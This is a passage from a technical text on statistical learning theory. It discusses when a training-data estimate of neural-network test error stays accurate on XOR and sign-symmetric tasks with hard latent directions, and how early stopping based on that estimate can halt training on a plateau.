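The test error estimated from the training data can match the true test error even when the network has found no feature, as the XOR runs at λ = 1 show. Both latent directions in the XOR problem are hard, because the two clusters with the same label lie opposite each other and the average projection given the label is therefore zero. As a result, in the limit, the overlaps stay at zero for any fixed number of steps. Lovig's theorem guarantees that the estimated and true test errors agree, and its state evolution predicts that neither falls below log 2, however large λ is. Any loss below log 2 in the simulations must have grown from the small projections of the cluster centres on the starting weights, which are about 0.13 for λ = 4 and d = 1,000.

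One of Han and Imaizumi's tests has the same feature. To test the estimator beyond single-index data, they used the label tanh(‖z‖) plus noise, where z contains ten latent projections. Reversing the sign of z does not change the label, so all ten directions are hard. The estimate still followed the test error at δ = 0.5, 1 and 2.

Lovig suggests using the estimate for early stopping, ending training when the next update would not lower the estimated error by a chosen amount. Like the common stopping rule discussed earlier, this could end training on the plateau before a neuron finds a hard direction, even if the estimate is perfect. Alternatively, Lovig suggests saving the weights at intervals and choosing the version with the lowest estimated error at the end, which works if the run continues past the plateau. But neither theorem guarantees that the estimate stays accurate for the roughly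 log d steps needed to get past the plateau.
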